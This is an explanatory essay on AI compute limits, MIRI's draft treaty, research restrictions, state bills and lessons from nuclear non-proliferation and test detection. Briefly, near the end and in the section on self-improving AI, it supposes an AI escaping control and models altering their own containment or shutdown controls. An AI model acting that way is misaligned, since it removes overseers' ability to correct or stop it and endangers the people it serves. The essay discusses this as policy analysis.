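Limits on chips and training runs would be much weaker if researchers could discover better methods in small experiments. In *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models*, Barnett (2025) investigated how large the experiments behind past methods had been. The result bears directly on MIRI's draft treaty. Barnett works at MIRI and helped write the treaty.

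Barnett listed 36 pretraining innovations used in Meta's Llama 3 or in DeepSeek-V3, two open-weight models whose developers published unusually full accounts of their methods. The list includes changes to the models' design, ways of filtering data and splitting text into tokens, and techniques for spreading a training run over thousands of chips. For each innovation, Barnett estimated the total compute used to train all the models in the original paper's experiments. A few authors supplied figures privately. Where the papers described the hardware, Barnett also recorded how many operations per second it could perform.

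Some of the totals are tiny. The transformer, the design behind almost all current language models, came out of experiments that took about 4 × 10¹⁹ FLOP on one machine with eight chips. A single H100 at full speed could repeat them in about 11 hours. Nine of the 36 innovations took a negligible number of operations. Most of these are faster ways of doing the same mathematics, so researchers could check them without training a whole model. But some of the nine needed a lot of hardware, such as a method for splitting a model across chips that was tested on the equivalent of nearly 500 H100s.

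Barnett then counted how many of the innovations would have been possible under various compute caps. A cap of 8 H100s would have ruled out only about half, as would a cap on total operations equal to the number OpenAI used to train GPT-2, its 2019 model. Barnett concluded that caps on compute alone probably would not slow algorithmic progress dramatically.

The thresholds in the draft treaty do even worse. None of the 36 innovations took 10²⁴ FLOP, even with all the experiments in a paper added together, so the ban on large runs would not have stopped any of them. For 24 of them, the total was below 10²² FLOP, where monitoring begins.

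The study may understate how much a cap would hurt. It counts only published experiments, and researchers usually try many ideas that fail. An idea that works on a small model may fail on a large one, and a laboratory under a strict cap could not easily find out. Thirteen of the innovations have no hardware figure, and ten of those took more than 10²² FLOP, so they probably ran on large clusters. The result for 8 H100s therefore covers only the other 23 innovations, 13 of which fit under the cap.

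Other omissions have the opposite effect. Researchers with fewer chips would use them more carefully and look for ideas that need little compute to test. Barnett also left out work done after pretraining, where experiments have usually needed less compute, and everything that closed laboratories keep secret.

The count also gives every innovation equal weight, though some matter more than others. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the transformer alone cut the compute needed for a given result by a factor of 7.2. Several of the others only help people who train on thousands of chips, so they would be of little use to anyone obeying a cap. The share of innovations that survive a cap is therefore a poor guide to how much progress would survive.

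The compute used to develop a new innovation also rose about 2.5-fold per year, excluding innovations that needed almost no operations. If the trend continued, a typical innovation in 2028 would take about 10²⁴ FLOP and 1,000 H100s, and caps at that level might start to slow progress. Still, Barnett shows that some of the field's most valuable ideas came from experiments that no proposed compute threshold would have restricted.

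### Why the draft treaty also restricts research

Scher and colleagues conclude that their proposed treaty has to restrict research as well as hardware. Steady improvements in method would let developers do more and more with the same permitted compute, until monitoring data centres was no longer enough. A sudden advance like the transformer could have the same effect with little warning. Researchers might also find an approach quite different from today's that needs few chips.

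Article VIII of the draft therefore restricts four kinds of work:

- better training methods for general-purpose AI, if they would significantly raise capabilities or dramatically reduce the compute required
- methods for training outside monitored facilities or evading the thresholds
- advances in manufacturing AI chips
- designs for faster or more efficient AI chips

A division of the treaty's technical body would sort restricted work into controlled research, which it would monitor, and prohibited research, which nobody could carry out, fund, teach or publish. Research on specific applications, such as medical diagnosis or materials science, would stay legal as long as it did not advance general AI abilities.

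The drafters cite several precedents for restricting research. Under the US Atomic Energy Act of 1946, information about making nuclear weapons is secret from the moment someone produces it, even in a private laboratory. The US government also treated encryption as a military export until 1996. The drafters acknowledge that such precedents show that governments can adopt these rules, not that the rules work.

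The rule on training methods is the hardest to apply, because it depends on the results of research that nobody has done yet. The inventors of the transformer tested it mainly on translating English into German and French. In 2017 a regulator would have had good reason to classify their work as research on a specific application, which the draft permits and even encourages. To ban the work, the regulator would have had to treat all new designs for language software as suspect.

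### Training a model from human feedback

Almost everyone who wants a halt also wants safety research to continue, but sorting research by purpose is hard because the same work often makes a model both safer and more useful. The clearest example is training from human feedback, which helped turn language models into products.

After pretraining, a model can continue a piece of text, but it may respond to a question with a list of similar questions. To correct this, the developer pays people to pick the better answer from each of many pairs. A second model, the reward model, learns to give answers scores that predict these choices. If answers A and B have scores *a* and *b*, the usual formula for the chance that a person prefers A is 1 / (1 + *e*^−(*a* − *b*)). Equal scores give 50%, and a lead of one point gives about 73%. The developer then adjusts the original model's weights so that its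 answers score higher, usually with a penalty for drifting too far from its earlier behaviour.

People who compare a model's answers mark down lies, insults and help with crimes, as well as answers that are confused or miss the point. Both kinds of judgment go into a single score, and training on that score makes the model both less harmful and more capable. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, a 2022 paper from OpenAI, reports that people preferred the answers of a model with 1.3 billion weights trained this way to those of GPT-3, which had 175 billion. The new models were also more truthful and produced less toxic text. Later that year, OpenAI used much the same method to make ChatGPT.

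Asking the researchers what they intended would not help either. Amodei co-wrote an early paper on training from human feedback, and he and several of his colleagues saw the method as a way to make AI do what people want. They were right, but Barnett is also right to count it as algorithmic progress, the kind of advance that a halt is meant to stop.

A compute threshold wouldn't help draw the line either. For the largest model in OpenAI's paper, the feedback stage took about 5 × 10²¹ FLOP, less than 2% of the compute for pretraining. The feedback stage's compute is about half the level at which monitoring would start under the draft treaty, and about a twentieth of the treaty's limit on further training.

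Not all safety work has this problem. Engineers can protect weights from theft or build stronger sandboxes without making a model smarter, and a regulator could list such work as permitted. The whitelist in the draft treaty is another partial solution, since developers could keep using approved training methods while new ones waited for review. But new safety methods would also have to wait, and finding them is one of the main reasons for a halt.

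### More ability without more training

Developers can also get better results from a model without changing its weights, by using more compute each time they run it. The model can reason for longer, try a problem many times, or work with copies of itself.

Suppose a model solves a hard problem on 5% of its attempts, and a program can check whether an answer is right. If the attempts are independent, the chance that at least one of 100 succeeds is 1 − 0.95¹⁰⁰, or about 99.4%. The gain from repeated attempts is smaller when the model keeps making the same mistake or the answers are hard to check. It is often large in programming and mathematics, where checking is relatively easy.

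The compute needed is tiny compared with training. Running a model takes about two operations per weight for each token. If a model with 100 billion weights writes 10,000 tokens on each of 100 attempts, it uses about 2 × 10¹⁷ FLOP, or one fifty-thousandth of the draft's monitoring threshold. That threshold would not apply anyway, because the draft defines a training run as a process that adjusts a model's weights. Article VIII could still cover research into better ways of using a model, but a developer could instead run an existing model for longer.

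In 2025 Scher and colleagues accepted this gap because they wanted people to keep the benefits of existing models, which did not then seem able to contribute much to building superintelligence. They warned that once AI could substantially automate its own development, a treaty would have to control the use of models as well as their training, which would take more invasive measures. That point now looks close, if it has not already arrived. AI leads 26% of the research and development at Anthropic, according to *How to govern self-improving AI* (Ginns, Preston and Murray, 2026). A treaty signed today would probably need controls on use that the 2025 draft left out.

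### What the finished model can do

A limit on dangerous abilities seems more sensible than a limit on computation, because those abilities are what people worry about. Scher and colleagues would prefer such a limit, but they rejected it because nobody can reliably predict what a model will be able to do before training it. By the time a test reveals a dangerous ability, the model exists and someone could steal it. A regulator could test at intervals during training and stop the run at the first warning sign, but this works only if the tests detect the ability early enough.

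Sanders and Representative Greg Casar chose a limit on abilities anyway. Their summary, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, defines superintelligence partly as AI that can "match or exceed human cognitive performance" across a broad range of domains or tasks. The definition also covers any system that someone could easily modify to do so, and any system able to plan and carry out the disempowerment of humanity. The bill would pause advanced AI development until a new federal agency was running and had set rules. The agency would enforce the ban and supervise the destruction of any superintelligence. Individuals who broke the law could face up to 20 years in prison.

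The first part of the definition is too broad for penalties that severe. Frontier models already match skilled people at many kinds of mental work, so a prosecutor could argue that the ban covers products now on sale. The part about disempowering humanity is much closer to the danger the bill's supporters have in mind, but no one can safely test for it directly.

Companies already use limits of this kind in their safety policies. *How to Say No to the Next AI Release* (Newman, Raman and colleagues, 2025) points out that the leading developers have largely defined the thresholds themselves. Another option is to limit the risk directly, for instance by forbidding models that raise the chance of a major cyberattack by more than a stated amount. *Risk Thresholds for Frontier AI* describes this approach as more principled but harder to carry out. Evaluators can watch a model break into a test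 network, but they can only estimate how much more often real criminals would succeed with its help.

### AI that does AI research

By late 2026 many lawmakers were more worried about recursive self-improvement than about any particular training run. In September Representative Ro Khanna announced plans for a bill to ban models that improve themselves recursively, or that alter their own core objectives, containment or shutdown controls. The ban would last until federal safeguards existed and an agency approved the activity. According to *'Civilizational extinction risk'* (Stan, 2026), the agency would license the training and deployment of models and place independent auditors inside every frontier laboratory.

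It is hard to decide how much human involvement should exempt a project from the ban. If the ban covered only AI that works entirely on its own, a company could avoid it by having an employee approve each change, even if the employee hardly looked at it. If it also covered partial automation, it would catch ordinary programming at every large AI company, since AI now writes most of the code. The Institute for Security and Technology, which has started a project on the problem, found no agreed signals for when automated AI research should trigger closer monitoring.

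California's SB 27, introduced on the same day as AB 1, avoids the definition by limiting quantities. From April 2027 it would cap the share of compute the largest developers could use for frontier research and development, including training, experiments and running AI agents. It would also make them wait before using a new model to automate that work, much like Anthropic's voluntary 14-day wait. The bill does not yet specify the percentage or the length of the wait. It applies to developers that spent more than $1 billion on frontier research in the past year and have trained a model with more than 10²⁵ FLOP.

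An advantage of capping the share of compute used for research is that nobody has to judge which experiments are dangerous. But a company that doubles its chips can double its research without exceeding the cap. The bill would also let a state agency set a minimum share for safety, and officials would then have to decide whether training from human feedback counts as safety work.

Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Analyzing SB 27*, support the bill and have advised one of its sponsors, but they identify several ways around it. The most serious is that both limits exempt models trained with less than 10²⁵ FLOP. They think a new model below that size, built with the latest methods, can probably already beat the larger but older models that companies could use after a wait of several months. A company could use such a model for its research and largely escape the delay. Developers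 could also choose how to count their own operations, and outside startups could use the newest models for AI research whose results later reach the developers. Independent checks of how companies divide their compute would begin only in October 2028, 18 months after the cap. They still think the bill could gain about a year at best. They recommend removing or revising the exemption, which would close the largest loophole but bring many more models under the rules.

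### A line in biology

Biology offers a precedent for restricting a loosely defined kind of research. In October 2014 the US government paused funding for certain gain-of-function studies, in which researchers give a virus new or stronger abilities. The pause covered work on influenza, SARS and MERS viruses if officials could reasonably expect it to make the virus more harmful, or more transmissible through the air, in mammals. It halted about 20 projects, roughly half of which the National Institutes of Health, the main federal funder of medical research, later allowed to resume. The pause ended in December 2017, when the Department of Health and Human Services introduced a review process for work likely to create enhanced pandemic pathogens.

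This line was fairly narrow, with three named kinds of virus and a funder that could judge each project, but it still depended on predicting results. In 2016 the NIH decided that the pause did not cover a project at the Wuhan Institute of Virology that combined parts of different bat coronaviruses. In one later experiment, mice infected with a combined virus became sicker than mice infected with the original. The NIH told Congress in 2021 that the researchers had not expected this, and that the viruses in the project were too distantly related to the one behind Covid-19 to have caused the pandemic. Senators and health officials were still arguing over whether the work had been gain-of-function research.

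A May 2025 executive order, *Improving the Safety and Security of Biological Research*, covered a much wider range of research. It paused federal funding for "dangerous gain-of-function research" on any infectious agent or toxin until officials had written a new policy, and gave them 120 days to do it. The definition covers research that could have "significant societal consequences" and that seeks or achieves any of seven outcomes, including greater transmissibility and resistance to useful drugs. The NIH told grant holders to check their own projects against this definition.

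The words "seeks or achieves" cover unexpected results, but they also mean that a permitted project can become forbidden because of its results. Some routine work also produces outcomes on the list. Microbiologists often grow drug-resistant bacteria to learn how resistance develops, and whether the order covers this depends on what counts as a significant consequence for society. A cautious university might stop such work to be safe.

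An AI ban would face the same problems on a larger scale. Officials could define the 2014 pause by naming three kinds of virus, but a useful improvement to AI might come from almost any part of computer science. They could also enforce the pause just by withholding grants, which would have little effect on companies that pay for their own research. A regulator would need the power to license or punish those companies.

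### Workable rather than correct

One reply to these difficulties is that a law needs only a line that people can follow, not a correct one. Speed limits save lives, even though no driver becomes dangerous at exactly one mile per hour over the limit. Similarly, in 1974 the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to limit underground nuclear tests to 150 kilotons, though a 149-kiloton explosion is hardly safer than a 151-kiloton one. Scher and colleagues favour numerical limits partly because they leave less room for argument than words like "dangerous".

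This is a good reply to anyone who rejects a threshold merely for being arbitrary, but compute is only a proxy for danger. A 150-kiloton bomb is as destructive today as it was in 1974, whereas a fixed threshold of 10²⁴ FLOP permits more capable models as training methods improve. The draft treaty lets its technical director tighten the thresholds immediately for up to 30 days, after which both the United States and China must agree to keep the change.

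People also adapt to numerical limits. After the Washington Naval Treaty of 1922 limited cruisers to 10,000 tons, the major navies built cruisers of almost exactly that size and put as much fighting power into them as they could. AI developers would have a strong incentive to do the same under a training cap of 10²⁴ FLOP, which could push their best researchers towards algorithmic work that the cap doesn't cover.

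A misplaced line matters more when the consequences of crossing it are more severe. If the EU's threshold covers a harmless model, its developer has to do unnecessary testing and paperwork. Under the draft treaty, the same mistake would stop the project. Nobody could train a new equivalent of DeepSeek-R1, which took about 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP, even though anyone can already download the original. A physics department with 24 H100s would have to move them to a monitored facility, and engineers could not design AI chips that use less electricity.

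If the treaty only limited compute, a small team could test an architecture as important as the transformer on eight chips without telling anyone, and a company with thousands of chips could run an existing frontier model continuously to search for better algorithms. The research restrictions are meant to close these gaps, but they rely on words like "significantly", which officials would have to interpret for experiments whose results nobody knows yet. Officials who interpret them strictly would stop a great deal of ordinary computer science, while lenient ones might miss the discovery that makes the compute limits useless.

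Scher and colleagues agree that restricting research is normally a bad idea, but they believe that even a 10% chance of human extinction would justify it. Someone who thinks the chance is one in a million would reasonably refuse to ban a chip design or a translation experiment on those grounds. Much of the disagreement over where to put the line comes from disagreement about how dangerous the technology is.

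## How was the spread of nuclear weapons limited, and which of those conditions does AI share?

In early 1939 physicists had much the same argument about a small chance of a very large disaster, when they had to decide whether to publish research that might lead to an atomic bomb. Leo Szilard, a Hungarian refugee in New York, wanted to keep it secret. Enrico Fermi, the leading nuclear physicist at Columbia University, replied "Nuts!" When their colleague Isidor Rabi asked why, Fermi said that a chain reaction was only a remote possibility, perhaps 10%. Rabi answered that 10% was not remote "if it means that we may die of it". Szilard, who tells the story in his reminiscences in *The Intellectual Migration*, thought that he and Fermi were both trying to be cautious, Fermi by playing down the danger and Szilard by assuming it was real and preparing for it.

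Szilard then asked physicists in several countries to hold back their results. His campaign is the closest precedent for the appeals to AI researchers.

### Szilard's campaign for secrecy

In December 1938, German chemists found that a uranium nucleus can split when a neutron hits it. If each split released neutrons that split more nuclei, the reaction would grow very quickly. If each split caused two more, the 80th generation alone would split about 10²⁴ nuclei, roughly the number in half a kilogram of uranium. The dangerous fact was therefore the number of neutrons each split released, which nobody had yet measured.

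On 2 February Szilard wrote to Frédéric Joliot, whose laboratory in Paris was likely to test whether splitting uranium releases neutrons. In the letter, which survives in their correspondence, he warned that a chain reaction might lead to extremely dangerous bombs, and promised to cable if physicists in America decided to restrict publication. Two days later Fermi also wrote to Joliot, without mentioning secrecy. When weeks passed without a cable, the French assumed that Szilard had dropped the idea, and in March they reported that splitting uranium does release neutrons.

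Szilard still came close to success, as the historian Spencer Weart describes in *Scientists with a secret*. The Columbia physicists had made the same discovery and had asked the *Physical Review*, the main American journal, to delay their papers. On 31 March Szilard's friend Victor Weisskopf cabled Paris to propose that physicists keep sending papers to journals, to establish who had discovered what, but that the journals not print them until it was safe. Laboratories in the United States, Britain, France and Denmark would exchange manuscripts privately. Two leading British physicists promised their support. Niels Bohr doubted that the secret could be kept but went along, and a competing group in Washington agreed to withhold its future papers.

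Joliot refused because he believed in open science, and he and his colleagues could hardly imagine that everyone would keep to such a pact. If others published first, the French might lose the money they needed to develop nuclear power. A misleading news release had also convinced them that the main results were already public in America. Later in April, Joliot told Szilard that he accepted an agreement in principle, but that it would have to cover every laboratory that could work on the question. AI companies now give similar reasons for not stopping alone.

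Weart found that only Columbia was hurrying to do the same experiment as the French, although the French thought laboratories everywhere were. A pact between the two laboratories might have kept the result secret for a while. Instead, on 22 April the French published an estimate of three to four neutrons per split (the true figure is about 2.5). The paper prompted scientists in Germany and Britain to alert their governments, which began to support research on uranium.

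Secrecy took hold in America a year later. In the spring of 1940 Fermi and a student, Herbert Anderson, found that carbon absorbs very few neutrons, so a reactor built with graphite could work. Fermi lost his temper when Szilard suggested keeping the measurement secret, but he agreed when the head of his department asked him to. German scientists later measured carbon themselves, wrongly concluded that it was unsuitable, and spent the war trying to get enough heavy water to use instead. Weart thinks publishing the American measurement might conceivably have changed the course of the war.

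In June the *Physical Review* printed a paper from Berkeley that revealed the first step towards making plutonium, and other physicists protested. Gregory Breit of the University of Wisconsin then persuaded journal editors to send him papers on fission before printing them. He promised authors that their work would eventually appear with its original date. *Atomic Energy for Military Purposes (The Smyth Report)*, the US government's official account of the bomb project, describes the arrangement as voluntary and very successful. Two papers on the discovery of plutonium, submitted in early 1941, came out only after the war (APS News, 2024).

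Breit's success shows that scientists can withhold publications without a law, though it helped that German troops were overrunning France at the time. But the scientists carried on with the research. Szilard had borrowed $2,000 to rent radium for his experiments, and he got Albert Einstein to write to President Roosevelt to win support for the work. He wanted secrecy so that Germany would not get the bomb first. AI companies already keep their best methods from competitors for commercial reasons. A halt would require them to stop the research as well.

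### Why governments guard uranium and plutonium

American secrecy did not prevent the Soviet Union from testing a bomb in 1949 or Britain from testing one in 1952. Governments have had more success controlling the materials, because obtaining them is the hardest step in making a bomb. Baker (2023) explains in *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* that design and assembly are relatively simple.

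Only 0.7% of natural uranium is uranium-235, the kind that sustains a chain reaction. Nearly all the rest is uranium-238. A typical power reactor needs fuel with 3.5% to 5% uranium-235, while weapons typically use 90% or more, according to the Union of Concerned Scientists' *Fissile Materials Basics*. Uranium counts as highly enriched at 20% or more, and someone with enough skill and material could make a bomb even at 20%. Enrichment is difficult because the two kinds are chemically almost identical and differ in weight by only about 1%. A plant needs at least 3.6 tonnes of natural uranium to get 25 kilograms of uranium-235, and in practice much more, because it cannot extract all the uranium-235.

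The other route is plutonium, which forms in a reactor when uranium-238 absorbs neutrons. A state then has to reprocess the fuel, chemically separating the plutonium from the used, highly radioactive uranium. The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation's *The Civilian and Military Characteristics of Plutonium* (2021) notes that the United States developed this process for its wartime bomb project.

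The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects nuclear sites around the world, has set a "significant quantity" for each nuclear material. This is roughly the amount from which someone might be able to make a bomb, allowing for losses during production. The agency also estimates how long a well-prepared state would need to turn the material into metal parts for a weapon.

| Material | Significant quantity | Time to make weapon parts |
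|---|---|---|
| Plutonium metal | 8 kg | 7–10 days |
| Highly enriched uranium metal | 25 kg of uranium-235 | 7–10 days |
| Plutonium in used reactor fuel | 8 kg | 1–3 months |
| Uranium below 20% enrichment | 75 kg of uranium-235 | 3–12 months |

*The IAEA's "Significant Quantity"* (Moore, 2025) explains that a bomb can be made with less than these quantities, which people often describe as the minimum. The US Department of Energy uses 4 kilograms for plutonium, half the IAEA's figure. If the IAEA adopted the lower number, it would have to inspect about twice as often, and it is already short of money. So even for nuclear weapons, the threshold partly reflects how much inspection governments will pay for.

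### The bargain of 1968

The *Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT)* opened for signature in July 1968. States that had exploded a nuclear device before 1967 (the United States, the Soviet Union, Britain, France and China) could keep their weapons but promised not to help anyone else get them. All other members promised never to make or acquire any. In return, they kept the right to peaceful nuclear technology, and every member agreed to negotiate in good faith towards disarmament.

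Members without nuclear weapons must accept safeguards. Each state tells the IAEA how much nuclear material it has and where. Inspectors then visit the sites, measure the material and check it against the state's accounts. Between visits they rely on cameras and on seals that show if someone has opened a container. They aim to notice the loss of a significant quantity before anyone could turn it into a weapon, so they visit more often where the material would take less time to convert.

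The treaty also restricts exports. A member may sell nuclear material, or equipment specially designed to make it, to a state without nuclear weapons only if the material will be under safeguards. In 1974 India, which had not joined, tested a nuclear device made with plutonium from a reactor that Canada had supplied for peaceful use. The main exporters responded by forming the Nuclear Suppliers Group, which coordinates stricter export rules.

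The great powers backed all this with pressure. In the 1970s the United States pushed South Korea and Taiwan, which both depended on it for protection, to stop working towards a bomb. The Washington Free Beacon's *The Perils of Pausing AI*, a 2026 opinion article, argues that American power did far more than the treaty to stop the spread, because most allies expected the United States to defend them. It concludes that a similar treaty would fail for AI. The argument fits South Korea well, but it fits Sweden and Switzerland less well, since both were neutral and still dropped their plans for a bomb. American pressure would also have been harder to apply without inspections to show who was complying.

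### Nine nuclear powers instead of twenty

In March 1963 President John F. Kennedy predicted that there might be 10 countries with nuclear weapons by 1970 and 15 or 20 by 1975. There are nine today: the five that the Non-Proliferation Treaty recognises, plus India, Pakistan, Israel and North Korea. The comparison is weaker evidence of successful non-proliferation than it looks, because Kennedy was arguing for a ban on nuclear tests and had reason to choose alarming numbers. According to Realtime1960s' *Following are some highlights from President Kennedy's news conference this evening*, he gave those figures for a world without such a ban. Still, dozens of countries now have the industry and the scientists to build a bomb, and very few have done so.

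Iraq nearly built a nuclear weapon while under inspection. It had joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty, but during the 1980s it secretly worked on enriching uranium, partly at a research centre that the IAEA visited regularly. The inspectors saw only the buildings that Iraq had declared. They uncovered the program after the Gulf War of 1991, when they had much wider powers. The IAEA began strengthening its inspection system in 1993, and in 1997 it adopted the Additional Protocol, an extra agreement that lets inspectors look for undeclared material and sites.

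Baker found no known major failure of safeguards in countries that have accepted the protocol. The older system repeatedly missed secret facilities, although in each case the weapons program ended or was discovered before it produced a bomb. This record is encouraging, but it can't include violations that are still secret, and a state that plans to cheat can refuse the protocol.

South Africa stayed outside the treaty and secretly built six bombs. It dismantled them around 1990, joined the treaty in 1991 and admitted two years later that it had built them. No other country has built its own nuclear weapons and then given them up. South Africa gave them up as the Cold War and white-minority rule were both ending, when the bombs had lost most of their purpose.

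North Korea is the worst failure. It joined the treaty in 1985, and in 1992 inspectors' samples suggested that it had separated more plutonium than it admitted. It announced its withdrawal in 1993, suspended the withdrawal during negotiations and finally left in January 2003. The treaty requires three months' notice, but North Korea claimed that it had already served almost all of that time in 1993. It tested a bomb in 2006 and now has perhaps 60 warheads, according to the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute's *Increasing focus on nuclear weapons amid heightened escalation risks* (2026). The inspectors had done their job, and other governments knew that North Korea was cheating, but those governments were not willing to do what was needed to stop it.

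SIPRI also reports that the system is weakening. In May 2026 the treaty's review conference ended without an agreed final document for the third time in a row.

### What the leading powers gave up

The 1968 treaty required little of the five states that already had the bomb. More than half a century after promising to negotiate disarmament, they still hold most of the world's 12,187 warheads. A halt in AI would require the most of whoever is ahead. That would be the United States and China, which control more than two thirds of the world's supply of computing power for AI, according to Klyman and Piliero's *AI and the A-bomb* (2024). An AI agreement closer to the 1968 treaty would let the leaders keep improving their models while everyone else stayed behind. American officials might like that, but it would not halt the most advanced research.

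Supporters of a halt reply that governments have a reason to stop AI that they never had with the bomb. A nuclear weapon normally stays under its owner's control, and it mainly threatens other people. An AI system that escaped control could destroy the country that built it. No government wants to cause that or have a rival cause it by accident, so even a government that meant to cheat would want all the others to obey the halt.

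This may be the best argument that a halt could attract more support than nuclear disarmament has, but it works only if leaders believe in the danger. A government that trusts its own engineers to control the system will be more attracted by its benefits than worried by its risks. Leaders had far better evidence of the danger in the nuclear case. Everyone had seen Hiroshima, whereas the Hugging Face incident killed no one. Baker notes that the Cuban missile crisis of 1962 also convinced governments to do more to prevent a catastrophe.

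### A weapon that nobody can sell

Few companies have had a reason to fight the rules against spreading nuclear weapons, because there is almost no way to make money from a nuclear explosion. This was less certain when the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty was drafted. Article V promises members cheap access to peaceful explosions, which engineers at the time hoped to use for digging harbours and canals, but no market ever developed.

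AI is mostly a commercial product. Klyman and Piliero report that companies built 51 notable AI models in 2023 and governments built two. A ban on better models would therefore face opposition from the companies' owners, staff and customers.

One reply is that it is hard to profit openly from something illegal. A company could not advertise a forbidden model or raise billions of dollars from the public to train it, which would remove much of the incentive that now drives the race. A ban would do less to deter those who could benefit from a model without openly selling it. A firm could secretly use one to trade shares or to write software that it sold as its own work, and an intelligence agency could use one without selling anything. A ban would probably work well against today's leading companies and less well against small secret projects, which would matter more as the companies withdrew.

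Civilian and military work are also easier to separate in nuclear technology than in AI. Klyman and Piliero describe hard lines between civilian and military nuclear work. The United States has nuclear energy arrangements with nearly 50 countries, which receive reactor fuel and agree not to enrich uranium themselves. By contrast, the same AI model might help a chemist design a drug or a terrorist make a nerve agent.

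The line between peaceful and military nuclear work is not sharp. France reprocesses spent fuel on a large scale to make fuel for power stations, so the claim that reprocessing has no peaceful purpose is wrong. Enrichment also serves both purposes. By the standard measure of effort, a plant that has enriched uranium to 5% for reactor fuel has already done about three quarters of the work needed to reach 90%, which is weapons grade. This is why diplomats have argued for more than 20 years over Iran's enrichment plants. But an inspector can test a sample of uranium to find out whether it is at 5% or 90%, and nobody has a comparable test for whether an AI model is dangerous.

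### When one violation is too many

The nuclear system has survived several failures. Suppose that 20 countries can build a forbidden weapon, and that each independently has a 5% chance of doing so over some period. On average one of them will, which most people would call a good result for non-proliferation. But the chance that none does is 0.95²⁰, or about 36%, so an agreement that needed perfect compliance would fail nearly two times in three.

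A halt to AI research aims to stop every developer, and the stricter it is, the more a violator stands to gain. If all the others had stopped, a single developer that kept going might build a lead that nobody could close. A tenth nuclear power, by contrast, would face nine others that could retaliate.

However, a pause may be useful even if compliance is imperfect. If it held for ten years before someone broke it, researchers would still have ten years to make AI safer. A secret project might also need several advances to reach a dangerous system, and other governments could discover it before then. The comparison with a tenth bomb is a stronger objection to a permanent ban, and it matters most to people who expect the first violation to be fatal.

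A working bomb is also clearly defined, which helps nuclear inspectors. Engineers do not build one by accident while trying to improve a power station, but AI researchers may not know what a new model can do until they have trained it. The amount of material needed for a bomb hardly changes either. Moore quotes an account showing that the IAEA still uses the uranium quantities it set in 1980. No one expects a limit on AI training to stay meaningful for that long.

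Inspectors could also have less time to catch a violator with AI than with nuclear weapons. A state that already has plutonium metal still needs at least a week to make the parts for a bomb. A data centre with 100,000 H100 chips running at 40% of full speed would pass 10²⁴ FLOP, the limit in MIRI's draft treaty, in about seven hours. It would take about a month to reach 10²⁶ FLOP, the threshold in California's law. Breakout, a rapid move from compliance to forbidden work, could therefore start and finish between two monthly inspections of a large data centre.

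### Chips in place of uranium

AI's most useful similarity to nuclear weapons is that it also depends on a scarce physical input. Klyman and Piliero compare advanced chips to enriched uranium and plutonium because nobody can train a frontier model without such chips and only a few countries can make them. Chip supply is in some ways more concentrated than uranium supply. One Taiwanese company, TSMC, manufactures most of the world's advanced AI chips, and one Dutch company, ASML, makes the machines that print their finest patterns. A few governments could therefore control where new chips go.

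Chips that companies have already bought would be harder to control. Plutonium has few ordinary uses and gives off radiation, but data centres hold millions of AI chips that do legitimate work. An owner can switch a chip from a permitted task to a forbidden one by loading different software, and neither task uses up the chip. Klyman and Piliero also warn that control over chips can limit who builds a model but does little once someone has released it.

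Baker is more optimistic about the chips themselves. He concludes that, with the right preparations, the foreseeable problems of checking AI training would be no worse than those nuclear inspectors overcame. Governments would need ways to inspect chips without exposing the owner's data and software. They would also need to set up a limited inspection system early, with powers they could expand when the political will appeared. Baker considers only training on thousands of specialised chips, and he leaves open whether governments would agree to any rules.

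His advice to start small comes from the nuclear record, where every strong inspection system grew out of a weaker one. The IAEA first inspected research reactors and only later all of a country's nuclear sites. The United States and the Soviet Union accepted inspections of their intermediate-range missiles before their long-range ones. Governments have spent very little on anything similar for AI, so the lack of a working system in 2026 is weak evidence that they could not build one.

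But the nuclear system took a long time to build. The treaty opened for signature 11 years after the IAEA was founded, and the agency adopted the Additional Protocol 40 years after its founding. AI inspectors could borrow many of the nuclear system's methods and move faster, but they would have to move far faster to help with the dangers Amodei expects within a year.

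## Can secret AI work be detected the way a nuclear test can?

Countries can often detect a nuclear test from outside, without inspectors or permission. In September 1949 an American aircraft flying between Japan and Alaska collected radioactive dust, and within three weeks President Harry Truman announced that the Soviet Union had exploded an atomic bomb, which Moscow had kept quiet about. Outsiders can see the largest AI data centres almost as easily, but they cannot see what the chips inside are doing, and a small experiment may leave no visible sign.

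### The traces of a nuclear test

An underground explosion pushes the surrounding rock outwards in all directions. This produces strong pressure waves, which pass through the Earth and reach instruments on the far side in about 20 minutes. In an earthquake, blocks of rock slide past each other, so more of the energy goes into slower waves that shake the ground from side to side or roll along its surface. Seismologists compare the two kinds of wave to tell explosions from earthquakes. They locate an explosion from the times the waves reached different stations.

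They can also estimate its size. A common formula for explosions in hard rock is:

magnitude ≈ 4.45 + 0.75 × log₁₀(yield in kilotons)

A 1-kiloton explosion therefore has a magnitude of about 4.45, and a 10-kiloton explosion has a magnitude of about 5.2. These estimates are rough because some kinds of rock carry the waves better than others.

Scientists need radioactive particles or gases to prove that an explosion was nuclear, because seismic waves alone are not enough. The most useful gas is xenon, because it hardly reacts with anything and can seep out through cracks in the rock for weeks after an underground test. Meteorologists use wind records to trace it back towards its source.

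The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty of 1996 bans all nuclear explosions. Its organisation in Vienna runs a monitoring network that is planned to have 321 monitoring stations and 16 laboratories that analyse samples. About nine tenths of these 337 facilities are working.

| Type of station | Planned number | What it records |
|---|---|---|
| Seismic | 170 | Waves in the ground |
| Radionuclide | 80 | Radioactive particles, and at half the stations xenon |
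| Infrasound | 60 | Sound in the air too low for people to hear |
| Hydroacoustic | 11 | Sound in the oceans |

The designers wanted the network to detect a 1-kiloton explosion anywhere on Earth, and in most places it can now detect smaller ones. The Hiroshima bomb had a yield of about 15 kilotons.

The network recorded all six of North Korea's tests, from 2006 to 2017. The first had a magnitude of 4.1, which the formula converts to about a third of a kiloton. More than 20 seismic stations detected it, although the network was little more than half finished. Two weeks later, a station at Yellowknife in northern Canada detected xenon. The sixth test had a magnitude of 6.1, or roughly 160 kilotons. Xenon has been less dependable than seismic waves. The stations found none after the second test, in 2009. After the third, in 2013, a Japanese station detected it only after 55 days.

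North Korea announced its tests, so this record is better evidence of how sensitive the instruments are than of whether they can detect a test that a country tries to hide. The treaty would let members demand an on-site inspection after a suspicious signal, but it has never come into force because the United States, China and several other countries whose ratification it requires have not ratified it.

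### Three inspections or seven

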